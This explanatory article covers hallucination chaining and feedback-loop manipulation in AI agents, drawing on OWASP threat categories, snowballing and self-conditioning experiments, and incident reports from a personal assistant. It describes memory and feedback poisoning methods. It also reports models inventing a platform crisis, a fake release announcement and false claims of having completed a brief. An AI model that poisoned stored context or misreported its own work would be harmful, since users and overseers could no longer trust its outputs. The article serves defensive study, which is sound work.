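# Hallucination chaining and feedback-loop manipulation in AI systems that reuse their own outputs

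## How a model's output becomes its later input

Hallucination chaining is a failure of AI systems that reuse their own text. A language model produces a false statement, the surrounding software adds it to text that a model reads later, and this leads to further false statements. It can happen in chatbots with a memory feature and in AI agents, which use a language model to work through a task in many steps with tools such as a search engine. The chain can start by accident, or someone can set it up on purpose.

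Researchers define "hallucination" in different ways. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual division into factuality hallucinations, which conflict with verifiable facts about the world, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from what the user supplied. For agents, it widens the term to cover fabricated or misjudged behaviour at any stage of the work. For tracking a false statement through a system, it is more useful to define a hallucination narrowly, as fluent model output that is false or unsupported by the evidence the model had. This definition includes unsupported guesses that turn out to be right, because a system that stores guesses will eventually store a wrong one.

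### What the model reads

A language model predicts what comes next in a sequence of text. It builds a reply in small pieces, adding each piece to the sequence before predicting the next. The model's context is all the text it reads before producing its next output. This usually includes the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, documents or search results that the application has fetched, and whatever the model has already written. Anything else the model can draw on comes from its weights, the numbers set during training.

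Ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights, so the model keeps nothing from an exchange once it finishes its reply. A chatbot appears to follow a conversation because the application resends the earlier messages with each new one. If it "remembers" in June that a user mentioned a nut allergy in May, a program saved a line of text about the allergy and inserted it into the June context. A memory entry is a saved item of this kind. It holds one fact, summary, rule or record of a past task, which the system stores outside the model and retrieves later.

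Saved text returns to the model without any built-in mark of whether it is true. Chat formats label who produced a message (the user, the model or a tool), but not whether it is accurate. A developer can attach provenance, a record of where an item came from. This helps, but the model receives the label as more text, and a statement with a correct source label can still be false. Summaries often drop even the source. If a user writes "I think the clinic closes at five" and the memory entry reads "Clinic closes at 17:00", the entry no longer shows who said it or that they were unsure.

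The notation that Lin and colleagues use for agents shows where the gap lies. They treat an agent's work as a loop. At step t the agent has a memory mₜ and a belief state bₜ, its working picture of a situation that it cannot observe in full. It takes an action aₜ, which can be a piece of generated text as well as a tool call. It then gets an observation oₜ₊₁ and a numerical reward rₜ, and two updates follow:

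mₜ₊₁ = L_M(mₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

bₜ₊₁ = L_B(bₜ, mₜ₊₁, aₜ, rₜ, oₜ₊₁)

The agent's own output, aₜ, is an input to both updates, and the next plan depends on the new belief state. The true state of the world is an input to neither. It reaches the agent only through the observation and the reward, so a false statement in aₜ can persist until one of those two happens to contradict it. Sometimes neither will, because the rest of the task never touches the point. There is a second weakness in the same equations: Lin and colleagues make the observation itself depend on the belief state, which means that an agent with a wrong picture may also misread the evidence against it. (This is a formal description of agents and not a measurement of how often any of it happens.)

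### Four routes back

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs influence its later inputs or training. A false output can pass through the loop by four main routes.

The shortest feedback loop stays within one conversation or task. Because the application resends earlier messages, an error in one reply becomes part of the context for every later reply. Similarly, an agent starts each new step from its trajectory, the record of its actions and observations so far in the task. If nobody saves any of this text, the error disappears when the conversation or task ends.

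A memory store removes that limit. A program, often the model itself, saves what seems worth keeping, and the system later searches the store for entries that resemble a new request. Some agents also save abstractions, which are rules, summaries or skills that the model infers from past trajectories for use in future tasks. A wrong rule can misdirect work that has little in common with the task it came from. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns developers in its guidance *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* that a single hallucinated fact in memory becomes "ground truth" for every agent that reads it next.

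Text can also leave the system and come back through other agents or the web. When one agent passes a result to another, the second may not see how the first reached it. On the web, a company can publish a page that a model wrote, a search engine can index it, and a model can later fetch it as a source. By then, the generated text has a web address and looks like outside evidence.

User ratings can affect later output even if the false text itself is never reused. Many products ask users to mark a reply as good or bad. Developers can use those ratings to rank candidate answers, choose examples for later contexts, or do preference tuning, which makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. If users tend to like a confident false answer, similar answers can become more common, even for people who never saw the original.

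Model collapse is a related problem in which developers repeatedly train models on text that earlier models generated. Over successive rounds, the models lose rare content and variety, and errors build up in the weights. Reuse in context involves no training, so the weights stay the same. One false sentence is enough, and the effect can appear in the next reply. An operator can delete a false memory entry, but nobody can simply delete one sentence's influence from a trained model. The two problems overlap in places. Preference tuning also changes weights, but it depends on people's judgements of outputs, while the standard case of model collapse needs only the generated text. A false web page can also appear as a search result and later become part of a training set.

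### One false fact in five stages

Suppose a school uses an AI assistant to help maintain its buildings. The caretaker asks how long the warranty on the new boiler lasts. The assistant has the installer's contract in its context, but the contract doesn't give the warranty's length. The assistant answers "five years" anyway. The warranty actually lasts two years, as stated in a separate document the assistant never opened. The answer looks plausible because many boilers have five-year warranties.

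At the end of the session, the assistant saves the entry "Boiler warranty: 5 years" to its memory store. The entry does no harm for a long time. Many saved entries are never retrieved, and this one might not have been either.

In the third year a pump fails, and the office manager asks who should pay. The system searches its store for the word "boiler" and adds the entry to the new context. Relying on the entry, the model tells the manager that the installer must fix the pump free of charge, and drafts a letter saying so. This conclusion follows from the entry but is false. Retrieval did not make this outcome certain, since the model might have ignored the entry, or the application might have fetched the real warranty document alongside it.

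The assistant then records the job as "Pump claim sent to installer under 5-year boiler warranty," which reinforces the error. The store now holds two entries that agree, and a person or model reading them may count them as two pieces of evidence, although the later entry is based entirely on the earlier one. If the manager liked the letter and gave it a good rating, that would also reinforce the error.

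Error propagation occurs when a system retrieves a stored error and the error affects its later behaviour, as happened with the mistaken letter. Error reproduction occurs when that behaviour leads the system to write the same error into a new memory entry. Before the second entry existed, the caretaker could have removed the error by deleting one line, but now the copy would survive that deletion, and nothing marks it as a copy. Agents that learn from their own past runs are especially exposed to error reproduction because writing new entries is part of how they are supposed to improve.

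The school's warranty error was accidental. Feedback-loop manipulation is the deliberate use of a loop to make a system keep, repeat or prefer a chosen output, and it can begin at several of the same stages. In memory poisoning, an attacker puts a false or harmful entry into the store. In feedback poisoning, an attacker gives ratings designed to make training favour a chosen false or harmful output. An attacker may not need a lasting store. Microsoft (2026) lists "session context contamination" in its taxonomy of AI agent failures, in which an adversary introduces data early in a session that biases the agent's later reasoning without triggering a safety control at any single step.

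Once the false text is in place, an accidental loop and a manipulated one run the same way, because an entry reading "5 years" looks identical whether a model guessed it or a fraudster planted it. But unlike a model that makes an accidental error, an attacker can choose a claim that benefits them, word it so that future searches will find it, and repeat it.

A semantic plausibility check tests whether the meaning of a statement fits known facts, other statements or cited evidence. The claim that a boiler has a five-year warranty passes a check against general knowledge, but a check against the contract finds no support for it. A feedback audit examines logged ratings, memory writes and reuse to establish who or what produced each one, what evidence it was based on, and what it changed. If the logs were kept, an audit could trace both of the school's entries to one unsupported reply.

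### How OWASP classifies the problem

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes free guidance for people who build and defend software. Its *Agentic AI* (2025), version 1.1 of a threat guide for AI agents, lists 17 numbered threats with mitigations for each. Two of these threats cover most of this topic.

The closer match is T5, "Cascading Hallucination Attacks". OWASP defines these as attacks that exploit "an AI's tendency to generate contextually plausible but false information", which can then spread through systems and disrupt decisions. OWASP expects false information to compound through reflection, self-critique or memory recall in a single agent, and through messages between agents when there are several. Elsewhere in the guide, OWASP also presents self-critique as a way for an agent to find and correct its own mistakes. Self-critique can have either effect,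 but an agent that rereads only its own text has little to correct it with.

The word "attacks" in OWASP's T5 heading fits only part of what OWASP describes. In its general account of cascading hallucinations, there is no attacker. An agent generates something inaccurate, and memory, tool use or other agents reinforce it. For example, one financial agent mistakes an anomalous transaction for a legitimate one, and later agents validate the mistake and act on it. All four scenarios under T5, however, involve an attacker. In at least one, the falsehood need not start as a hallucination, because the attacker injects false currency rates that agents then trade on. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, describe agent hallucinations as errors that arise within the agent, so in their usage a planted exchange rate would be bad input, regardless of what the agent then did with it.

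T1, "Memory Poisoning", involves putting malicious or false data into an agent's memory to change its decisions. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker keeps reinforcing a false pricing rule in a travel agent's memory until the system registers chartered flights as free. OWASP includes short-term memory within a session as well as long-term storage, so T1 covers much of what Microsoft calls session context contamination. T1 also overlaps with T5, which is roughly about how false material spreads rather than where it gets in. OWASP's example of a sales assistant whose long-term memory fills up with injected false product details is listed under T5 but would fit T1 equally well.

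In December 2025 OWASP (2025) also released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026, developed with more than 100 experts. The entries closest to hallucination are ASI06, "Memory & Context Poisoning", and ASI08, "Cascading Failures", though none of the ten titles contains the word. The launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), summarises ASI06 as poisoning that changes behaviour long after the first interaction, and ASI08 as false signals that pass through automated pipelines with growing impact. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of the ASI06 entry emphasises that the system keeps trusting content that an attacker controls.

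Accidental chains fit better under ASI08. Adversa AI's *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, a security vendor's guide to that entry, includes a hallucination among the faults that can start a cascade. OWASP's own material supports this reading. Version 0.8 of AIVSS, its system for scoring the severity of agent risks, links ASI08 to a category called "Agent Cascading Failures". That category includes "Hallucination Propagation", in which one agent's hallucinated output becomes input that other agents or systems treat as legitimate. OWASP says this may happen accidentally or because an adversary induces it, for instance with vague prompts or crafted tool descriptions. It does not claim that the categories match one to one, and it marks memory manipulation and cascading failures as overlapping in both directions. The threat guide's general account of cascading hallucinations describes the school's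 boiler better than either Top 10 entry does, because nobody poisoned the memory store and the chain of errors involved only one agent.

These lists all show which threats experts consider important, but they do not measure how often anything happens. The T1 and T5 scenarios are illustrations. In the launch announcement, Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite real incidents, including an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini for ASI06, but none for ASI08. The AIVSS document reports a December 2025 survey in which contributors ranked ten agent risks by severity. Memory manipulation ranked in the upper middle and cascading failures ranked lower, apparently because respondents saw cascading failures as the consequence of earlier failures. The average scores for the ten risks differed by at most 31% of the available range, so the order is not a strong result. The ranking is also based on how bad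 contributors thought each risk would be rather than on a count of cases.

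## Errors that cause more errors within a single run

Experiments can establish how often one false output leads to another, which expert rankings can't. The loop within a single run is the easiest to study because researchers can add an error to the text the model rereads, or remove one, and count the errors that follow.

### A wrong answer and its justification

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named the effect "hallucination snowballing" in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They put 1,500 yes/no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. A third of the questions asked whether a number was prime, a third whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and a third whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and explained afterwards. For example, GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime, then supported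 this with the factorisation 13 × 745, which equals 9685.

On average, ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83% wrong. Zhang and colleagues then took the false claim out of each wrong explanation and asked the same model about it in a new session, for instance whether 13 divides 9677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%, so ignorance doesn't explain most of them. A more likely cause is that the models gave an answer before working it out. The questions take several steps, so a model that answers in its first word is partly guessing, and after writing "No" it will naturally continue with a reason for "No".

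A general lean towards "No" could explain the prime-number result, but it can't explain the senator and flight results. A model with that lean would wrongly deny that 9677 is prime and then correctly deny that 13 divides it. In the senator and flight questions, the wrong answer was "Yes", and the model had to answer "No" later to reject its own claim.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering cut the average error rates to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4, but the remaining errors still led to more errors. GPT-4 gave 58 wrong answers under this prompt, and 55 of them contained a false claim that it rejected when asked about it separately.

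*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) examines the same pattern in longer factual answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The smallest model was 1.28 times as likely to make an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, and the largest was 2.85 times as likely. Some of this is because a model that knows little about a topic will make several unsupported claims about it, even if none causes the next. Restricting the comparison to answers that contained both kinds of claim reduced the ratios to 1.08 and 1.71. The ratio can also grow because larger models make unsupported claims less often after a supported one, so a higher ratio doesn't show that they make more errors overall.

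### Conversations that do not recover

In a conversation, the early error is often an assumption. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took instructions for tasks such as writing a function or solving a word problem and split them into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores averaged 39% lower than when the model got the whole instruction at once. Models given all the pieces in a single list kept about 95% of their original score, so rewording doesn't explain the drop.

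Most of the loss came from inconsistency. For the same instruction, a model's good and bad runs ended about 50 points apart on a 100-point scale. The outcome was closely related to when the model first attempted a full answer. In the coding and maths tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 points when that attempt came in the first fifth of the turns and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Later attempts also kept material from earlier ones, and even the correct final programs were 27% longer than correct programs written from a complete instruction. Laban and colleagues suggest that the model fills a gap with a guess, then treats the guess as one of the user's requirements.

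Repeating earlier information helped a little. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59 points when it got the instruction in pieces, one at a time, 65 when the user also restated all the earlier pieces at every turn, and 93 when it got the full instruction at once. The two reasoning models tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, deteriorated about as much as the other models. They wrote longer replies, which had room for more assumptions.

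These results don't isolate the effect of the early answer, because nobody changed that answer while keeping the rest of the conversation fixed. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the diagnosis. They attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models infer, rather than to a lack of capability, and report a method that significantly reduces the drop. Their explanation fits the first wrong guess well but seems weaker for what happens afterwards, since by the last turn the user has supplied everything the task needs.

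### A running sum with planted errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) controlled the model's history in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They designed a task so simple that planning and background knowledge hardly matter. The model gets a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In the basic version, the model receives one word per turn. It must look up the word's number, add it to the running total and reply with only the new total.

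Every model except the two smallest, which have 4 billion parameters each, got the first turn right, but all of them failed over many turns. Even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

Some decline is inevitable. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and steps are independent, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ. The chance falls to one half after about

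H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps. At 99% accuracy per step, H is 69, and at 95% it is 14. But this formula assumes that p stays constant, and Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

Measuring that meant separating new mistakes from old ones that the model carries forward. Suppose the values to add are 20, −7, 12 and 5.

| Turn | Value to add | True total | Model's total | Amount the model added | Correct update? |
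|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| 2 | −7 | 13 | 15 | −5 | No |
| 3 | 12 | 25 | 27 | 12 | Yes |
| 4 | 5 | 30 | 31 | 4 | No |

The model made only two mistakes, on turns 2 and 4, but the total is wrong from turn 2 onwards. Sinha and colleagues score each turn by its update, so turn 3 counts as correct because the model added the right amount to the wrong total. If they had scored the totals, one mistake would have made every later turn count as wrong, and errors would have seemed to multiply even if that mistake had no effect on later arithmetic. They call the feedback effect self-conditioning, which means that seeing the mistake on turn 2 makes a new mistake, like the one on turn 4, more likely.

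A long history might also reduce accuracy just by being long. To separate the effect of length from the effect of errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past replies with artificial ones in the same format, containing a chosen share of errors. If every past reply is correct and the model still does worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, the drop is due to length. If accuracy on turn 100 falls as the share of errors rises, that drop is due to the errors, because the length hasn't changed.

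With an error-free history, accuracy on turn 100 was below its starting level, though larger models lost less. The largest models tested without thinking, which included DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 and had more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy on turn 100 fell consistently, even in the very large models. Larger models therefore lost less accuracy over long runs, at least up to 100 turns, but were still prone to self-conditioning, in which earlier errors lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a history full of errors works like a set of examples, and that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way continues the pattern, including the mistakes.

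### What weakens the loop

Telling models to check their own work brought at most a temporary gain when Sinha and colleagues tested it. Their prompt told models to re-examine the last total on every turn, and to recalculate the whole sum if necessary, before adding the next value. Gemma3 models that wrote out their working were more accurate at first, but the checks used up the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Qwen3 models in thinking mode gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

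Majority voting also helped little. On each turn, Gemma3-12B produced several answers and the system kept the most common one. This used about as much computation as writing out the working but helped much less. All the answers on a turn came from the same model reading the same history, so a bad history could bias them in the same direction. This weakness also matters for detectors based on repeated sampling.

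Removing the history was more effective. A sliding window limits the model's input to its most recent turns, and the smaller the window, the longer Gemma3-12B kept going. Part of that gain may come from the shorter context rather than from having fewer mistakes in it. The window can't correct a total that is already wrong. In the example above, a model given only turn 3 would continue from 27.

The window works here because the latest total sums up everything that came before. To calculate the next total, the model needs only the latest one, the new word and the dictionary, which has to stay in the context. In most conversations, the latest turn doesn't sum up the earlier ones. A user may mention an allergy on turn 2 and ask for a recipe on turn 40, and a window of ten turns would discard the allergy along with any earlier mistakes.

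The clearest success came from "thinking" models, which developers train to generate a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. With thinking switched on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier reply in the history was wrong. Prompting Gemma3 models to write out their working did not achieve this. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Training that rewards correct results may weaken the habit of continuing a pattern, and the software removes old reasoning from the context, so each turn starts fresh. The reasoning they inspected did not refer back to earlier totals. The task makes that easy because the planted errors affected only the model's replies, so a model could recalculate the sum from the user's words and the dictionary, which remained correct.

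### Recognising, calculating and counting

In a running-sum task, a model gives only one number per turn, so a wrong answer does not show what caused the error. Sinha and colleagues found that models were almost perfect when they only looked up values or only added pairs of numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when models kept a running total of numbers given directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

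In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored such components separately within the same run. The task has Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, process 400 records one at a time. For each record, the model writes a counter that goes up by one, copies a code, and adds two numbers. If the code has appeared before, it must mark the record as a duplicate instead. Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two machines, leaving the model's own answers in its history.

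Without any added text, the model got worse at recognising duplicates. On one machine, the risk of an error rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The model failed to recognise some codes it had last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier. It also reported new codes as old more often, once in 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 afterwards. Copying and adding stayed roughly stable, and the counter never failed in 8,000 steps. A sliding window would be a poor remedy because it would discard the codes that the model needs to recognise.

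When Serval added a block of irrelevant prose and codes before each record, it caused counter errors in all 20 runs but affected copying and adding much less, if at all. Adding a list of the codes already seen reduced duplicate errors to about a quarter of their usual rate on one machine, but it also caused counter errors in all 20 runs. A developer who inserts retrieved notes to help with one part of a task may therefore cause errors in another.

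Serval also planted an error partway through a run by changing the counter in the model's last answer to ten more than its true value. In all 20 runs, the counter then stayed ten too high. The model carried the error forward, as on turn 3 of the running sum, by correctly adding one to a wrong number. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, the counter recovered within two steps in all 20 runs.

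A single reminder was less reliable. With the irrelevant text still arriving at every step, 15 runs had a counter error and got one reminder immediately afterwards. Eight of them returned to the true count for at least five steps, but four of those eight later went wrong again. The reminders were always right because Serval's program had the true count. An ordinary application would need its own reliable source, such as a counter kept in conventional code.

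### Thinking models on harder problems

Qwen3's success with thinking doesn't carry over to harder problems. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to verify each one, and asked for a new solution. They tested 11 models on maths, science, code and puzzles, but tested the proprietary models only on competition maths. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the harder problems from two 2025 competitions, first without and then with one wrong solution in the context.

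| Model | AIME, no draft | AIME, one wrong draft | HMMT, no draft | HMMT, one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 91.1 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 49.7 | 36.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 58.6 | 20.5 |

Thinking does not reliably remove the effect outside simple tasks, although the strongest models lost little. The frontier results come from 13 AIME problems and 21 HMMT problems, with 16 attempts at each. On an earlier HMMT set, GPT-5 did about one point better with a wrong draft than without one. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently. The drafts came from a few open-weight models, so most of the results measure how wrong text in general affects a model, rather than how its own mistakes do.

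The contrast with the running sum probably comes from what the old text contains. An earlier total answers an earlier question, and Qwen3 could ignore it when reasoning. A failed draft addresses the same problem the model is solving, and the prompt instructs the model to read it. In most cases, labelling the draft as wrong did not restore normal accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B did badly even when it had correctly identified the draft as wrong, while the Nemotron models, another open-weight family, partly recovered. On an arithmetic puzzle, new solutions were structurally closer to the wrong draft than solutions written without a draft were.

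In one of the tests that did use a model's own output, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its previous attempt, and its accuracy gradually fell. When it solved each problem several times from scratch and took the most common answer, its accuracy rose. Voting may have worked better here than in the running sum because the separate attempts had no shared history that could lead to errors.

Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start from scratch after judging a draft wrong. With one wrong draft in the context, the training raised its score on the 2024 AIME problems from 17.5% to 40.6%, compared with 51.9% with no draft. But the model also made less use of correct drafts.

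Models often repeat a specific wrong answer that is already in their context. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports tests of seven open-weight models on multiple-choice science questions, where the context contained wrong answers from the user or from the model's earlier turns. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices matched one of those answers. With four options and one wrong answer in the context, random guessing among the three wrong options would match it a third of the time. The models also became more confident when the context contained an answer, even a wrong one.

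Evidence from agents doing realistic work is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated, looking for agents that kept repeating or building on earlier mistakes. They estimate that this happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text). These estimates are judgements about failed runs only, and nobody reran the tasks with the mistakes removed.

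Removing earlier errors from the history might not be enough. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that researchers established self-conditioning using planted histories, with no environment for the model to act on. In the running sum, the error exists only in the written total, so correcting the text corrects the error. But an agent that sends a payment to the wrong account changes something outside its context. If the software deletes that step from the history, the money is still in the wrong account, and the agent no longer has a record showing that it needs to get the money back.

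## An assistant that turned error messages into news

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the task and often planted the error. Failures in daily use provide a different kind of evidence because nobody designs them and the operator has to reconstruct them afterwards. *Why Your Control Plane Is a Convergence Engine, Not a Policy Engine* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that runs on a Mac Mini and uses OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents. The assistant sends its user digests and notifications through WhatsApp and other channels.

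In June 2026 Wu published a study of what had gone wrong with the assistant, which had run continuously since March with about 40 scheduled jobs, models from eight providers and a store of notes. Over eight weeks Wu documented 22 silent failures, in which nobody received an error signal they could act on. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. By the end the system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour, which passed during most of the incidents.

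Wu classes four of the 22 as chained hallucination and fabrication, and calls this class "fail-plausible". Engineers already use "gray failure" for a fault that harms part of a system while monitoring shows no problem. In a fail-plausible failure, a model also turns the fault into a fluent, believable account, which the system delivers to the user.

Wu and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sorted the incidents into classes without an independent reviewer. Wu discloses that Claude also helped write the incident reports and the study. The records are public, so outsiders can check the counts, but the assigned classes and causes are the judgement of Wu and Claude, who ran the system.

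### The "Hugging Face platform crisis"

One of the nightly jobs looks for connections across about 290 notes. In its first stage, a model reads the notes in portions and extracts what the job calls signals. In its second stage, a model reads the collected signals and writes a digest for the user.

The failure began when the system collected text from the web that contained an invalid character. One common way of encoding text stores some characters, including most emoji, as a pair of codes called surrogates, and this text contained a surrogate without the other half of its pair. The stray surrogate stopped the program while the first stage was writing its request to the model, so the request was cut short. The software that handles requests to the models rejected it with error 400, the standard web code for a malformed request.

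Up to this point it was an ordinary bug, and the rejection was correct. Command-line programs normally send results to standard output and diagnostics to standard error, but the first stage's logging function wrote its diagnostics to standard output. The script that had called it saved everything from that channel as signals, so the cache filled with lines reading "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" (JSON is the format of the request).

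The second-stage model received these lines along with an instruction to find signals across different fields. It wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets), and the system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

Wu's explanation is that a batch of error codes is most likely to appear in a story about platform trouble. This explains why the model invented a crisis, but not why the crisis involved Hugging Face. The notes may well have mentioned the company already, since one of the system's other jobs is named "hf_papers". Wu does not report giving the model the same error lines again, so we can't tell from this incident how often it would have invented a story.

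Wu made four repairs: sending diagnostics to standard error, removing stray surrogates, setting a policy for encoding errors, and adding instructions that warn the model about polluted input. The first repair broke the chain. It added `>&2`, which redirects a command's output to standard error, so the script captured only real results. A stray surrogate could still have spoiled a request and left the digest short of material, but the second model would have had no error text to interpret.

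Only the last step in this chain is strictly a hallucination. The error lines correctly reported that the software had rejected the request, and they even contained the word "Error". They did harm because they appeared where the first model's output should have been, and the instructions presented them as signals.

### Three more fabrications

In another incident, a watchdog (a program that monitors other programs) issued an alert, and the software saved it in the chat history, wrongly labeled as an ordinary message from the assistant. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question about system architecture. The model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert and told the user to grant Full Disk Access to part of cron, the program that starts scheduled jobs.

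Weeks later Wu discovered that macOS had been denying disk access to jobs started by cron, which had caused backups to an external drive to fail for 60 days. The invented advice had pointed roughly towards this real problem elsewhere in the system. Wu still counts it as a fabrication because the model had no evidence for it.

In the third case, the model call for a weekly review failed, so a backup shell script filtered some existing text and presented the leftover headings as the review. The script also recorded in a status file that a model had written the review, as it did on every run. The result passed casual inspection for weeks. Wu calls this "a hallucination implemented in shell". That uses the word loosely, since no model produced the text, but a person or program reading the status file would have been just as misled.

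In the fourth case, the software gave a model a list of the day's most relevant papers as background for an evening digest. The model inferred that the user's own project must have shipped, and announced a community release. It gave a real version number that appeared only in the project's internal changelog, and made up a source tag for the announcement. The papers were genuine, but the model had no information about why it was given them or where they came from.

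None of the four chains began with a hallucination. In the three that involved a model, the model received accurate text in a place or form that suggested a different meaning, so fact-checking the inputs would have found no errors.

DeLong (2026), in *The LLM-Generating Machine Underneath the Dining-Room Side-Table Hallucinates Again*, describes a similar failure on a separate OpenClaw installation. Every three hours, a script looks for new documents to email, and a Google model running on his own hardware then reports the result. One day in July, the script's result was "No new briefs to send", but the model wrote that it had completed a comprehensive brief. The system had written and emailed that brief three weeks earlier.

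Here the script's message was correct and reached the model by the right route, so Wu's three-character repair would have changed nothing. DeLong asked Claude Opus 4.8 to investigate, and it reported dozens of similar inventions in the logs, going back to June. It recommended forwarding the script's own message without using a model. DeLong thinks the diagnosis is probably right, but notes that the second model may have made some of it up.

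### A note that silenced replies for 13 hours

OpenClaw can run an agent at regular intervals without waiting for a user message, a feature it calls a heartbeat. According to OpenClaw's *HEARTBEAT.md template*, the file of that name holds the checklist for these runs, and OpenClaw skips the scheduled model call if the file contains only blank lines, comments or similar filler. According to the heartbeat documentation under the framework's earlier name, Clawdbot, the model should reply with a fixed code word when nothing needs attention. The software removes the code word and discards the reply if little else remains.

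Just after handling an alert, Wu's agent wrote "task complete" notes in HEARTBEAT.md, apparently mistaking the file for scratch space. Because the file was no longer empty, the heartbeat instructions took effect, and for 13 hours the model answered every message from the user with the code word. The software removed the code word each time, so the user received nothing.

This was a feedback loop because the agent's output changed the instructions for its later replies. It was not a hallucination, since nothing in Wu's account suggests that the note was false, and the code word was the reply the instructions called for. Wu classifies the incident as an operational failure, not as one of the four fabrications. The system now intercepts the agent's attempts to write to reserved files and substitutes harmless comments.

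### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu attributes nearly every incident to three causes. The trigger is the outside event that starts it, the amplifier is the design flaw that spreads the damage, and the concealer is whatever keeps people from noticing. In the platform crisis, the trigger was the stray surrogate, and the amplifier was logging diagnostics to a channel that another script read as data. The concealer seems to have been the second model, because its readable digest left no sign of a failed request. In the weekly review, the status file hid the failure.

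A concealer can also mislead the people investigating. While Wu was looking into the failed backups, macOS was also silently blocking the diagnostic tools, so they returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal.

The breakdown helps operators decide what to repair. They can't anticipate every trigger, because new malformed characters can always arrive from outside the system. Amplifiers and concealers are part of the system's own design, so their number is limited. Removing stray surrogates keeps one accident from happening again, whereas redirecting the log protects the digest from any diagnostic message the logging function might write. Wu says that every recurrence in the study followed a repair that fixed only the trigger.

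Quick repairs were especially tempting because an AI did much of the engineering. Wu observes that the AI collaborator tends to match symptoms to plausible fixes very quickly. In one incident, this led to five successive fixes when the proper solution was to copy a single file.

In another incident, an evening digest failed two days running with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" because daytime jobs had used up a backup model provider's free allowance. The provider's response included this explanation, but three layers of software each discarded part of the response, leaving only the code. Here the message reached a person, who could do nothing with it. Wu warns that in agent systems the next reader is often another model, which may fill in the missing explanation itself.

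To stop repairs from being forgotten, Wu turned some of them into general rules, such as always sending diagnostics to standard error, and wrote programs that scan the whole codebase for violations. By the end of the study, there were 23 rules and 14 scanners. Wu recorded no recurrence of any problem that had a scanner, but eight weeks is a short trial and the newest scanners had barely been used.

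### Who noticed the failures

A person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the silent failures, often from a vague impression such as "this digest looks shallow". Automated tests found almost none, partly because of how Wu chose the incidents, since a fault that a test had caught would never have become a silent failure. Wu acknowledges that the 70% may also be partly due to an unusually attentive user.

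Wu's earlier posts describe the same pattern. In April, Wu reported that WhatsApp notifications had failed for three days while all 692 tests then in place passed. Three scheduled jobs had started without their settings and used a placeholder phone number. The user noticed that no notifications about papers were arriving. Later, a new daily analysis job did not run because nobody had added it to the scheduler, and the user noticed after 48 hours.

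In both cases the user could see that something was missing. A fabrication is harder to notice because a message arrives on time and in the usual style. The study can only include failures that somebody found, so a false digest that nobody questioned would not be among the 22. Four is therefore the minimum number of fabrications for this one system over eight weeks, and it can't be used to estimate how often other systems fabricate.

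*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines a broader sample of 1,030 execution records from seven agent frameworks and confirms 170 silent failures of a different kind. These are security problems in work that passed its unit tests, which check pieces of code separately. They support Wu's distrust of passing tests but don't involve invented content.

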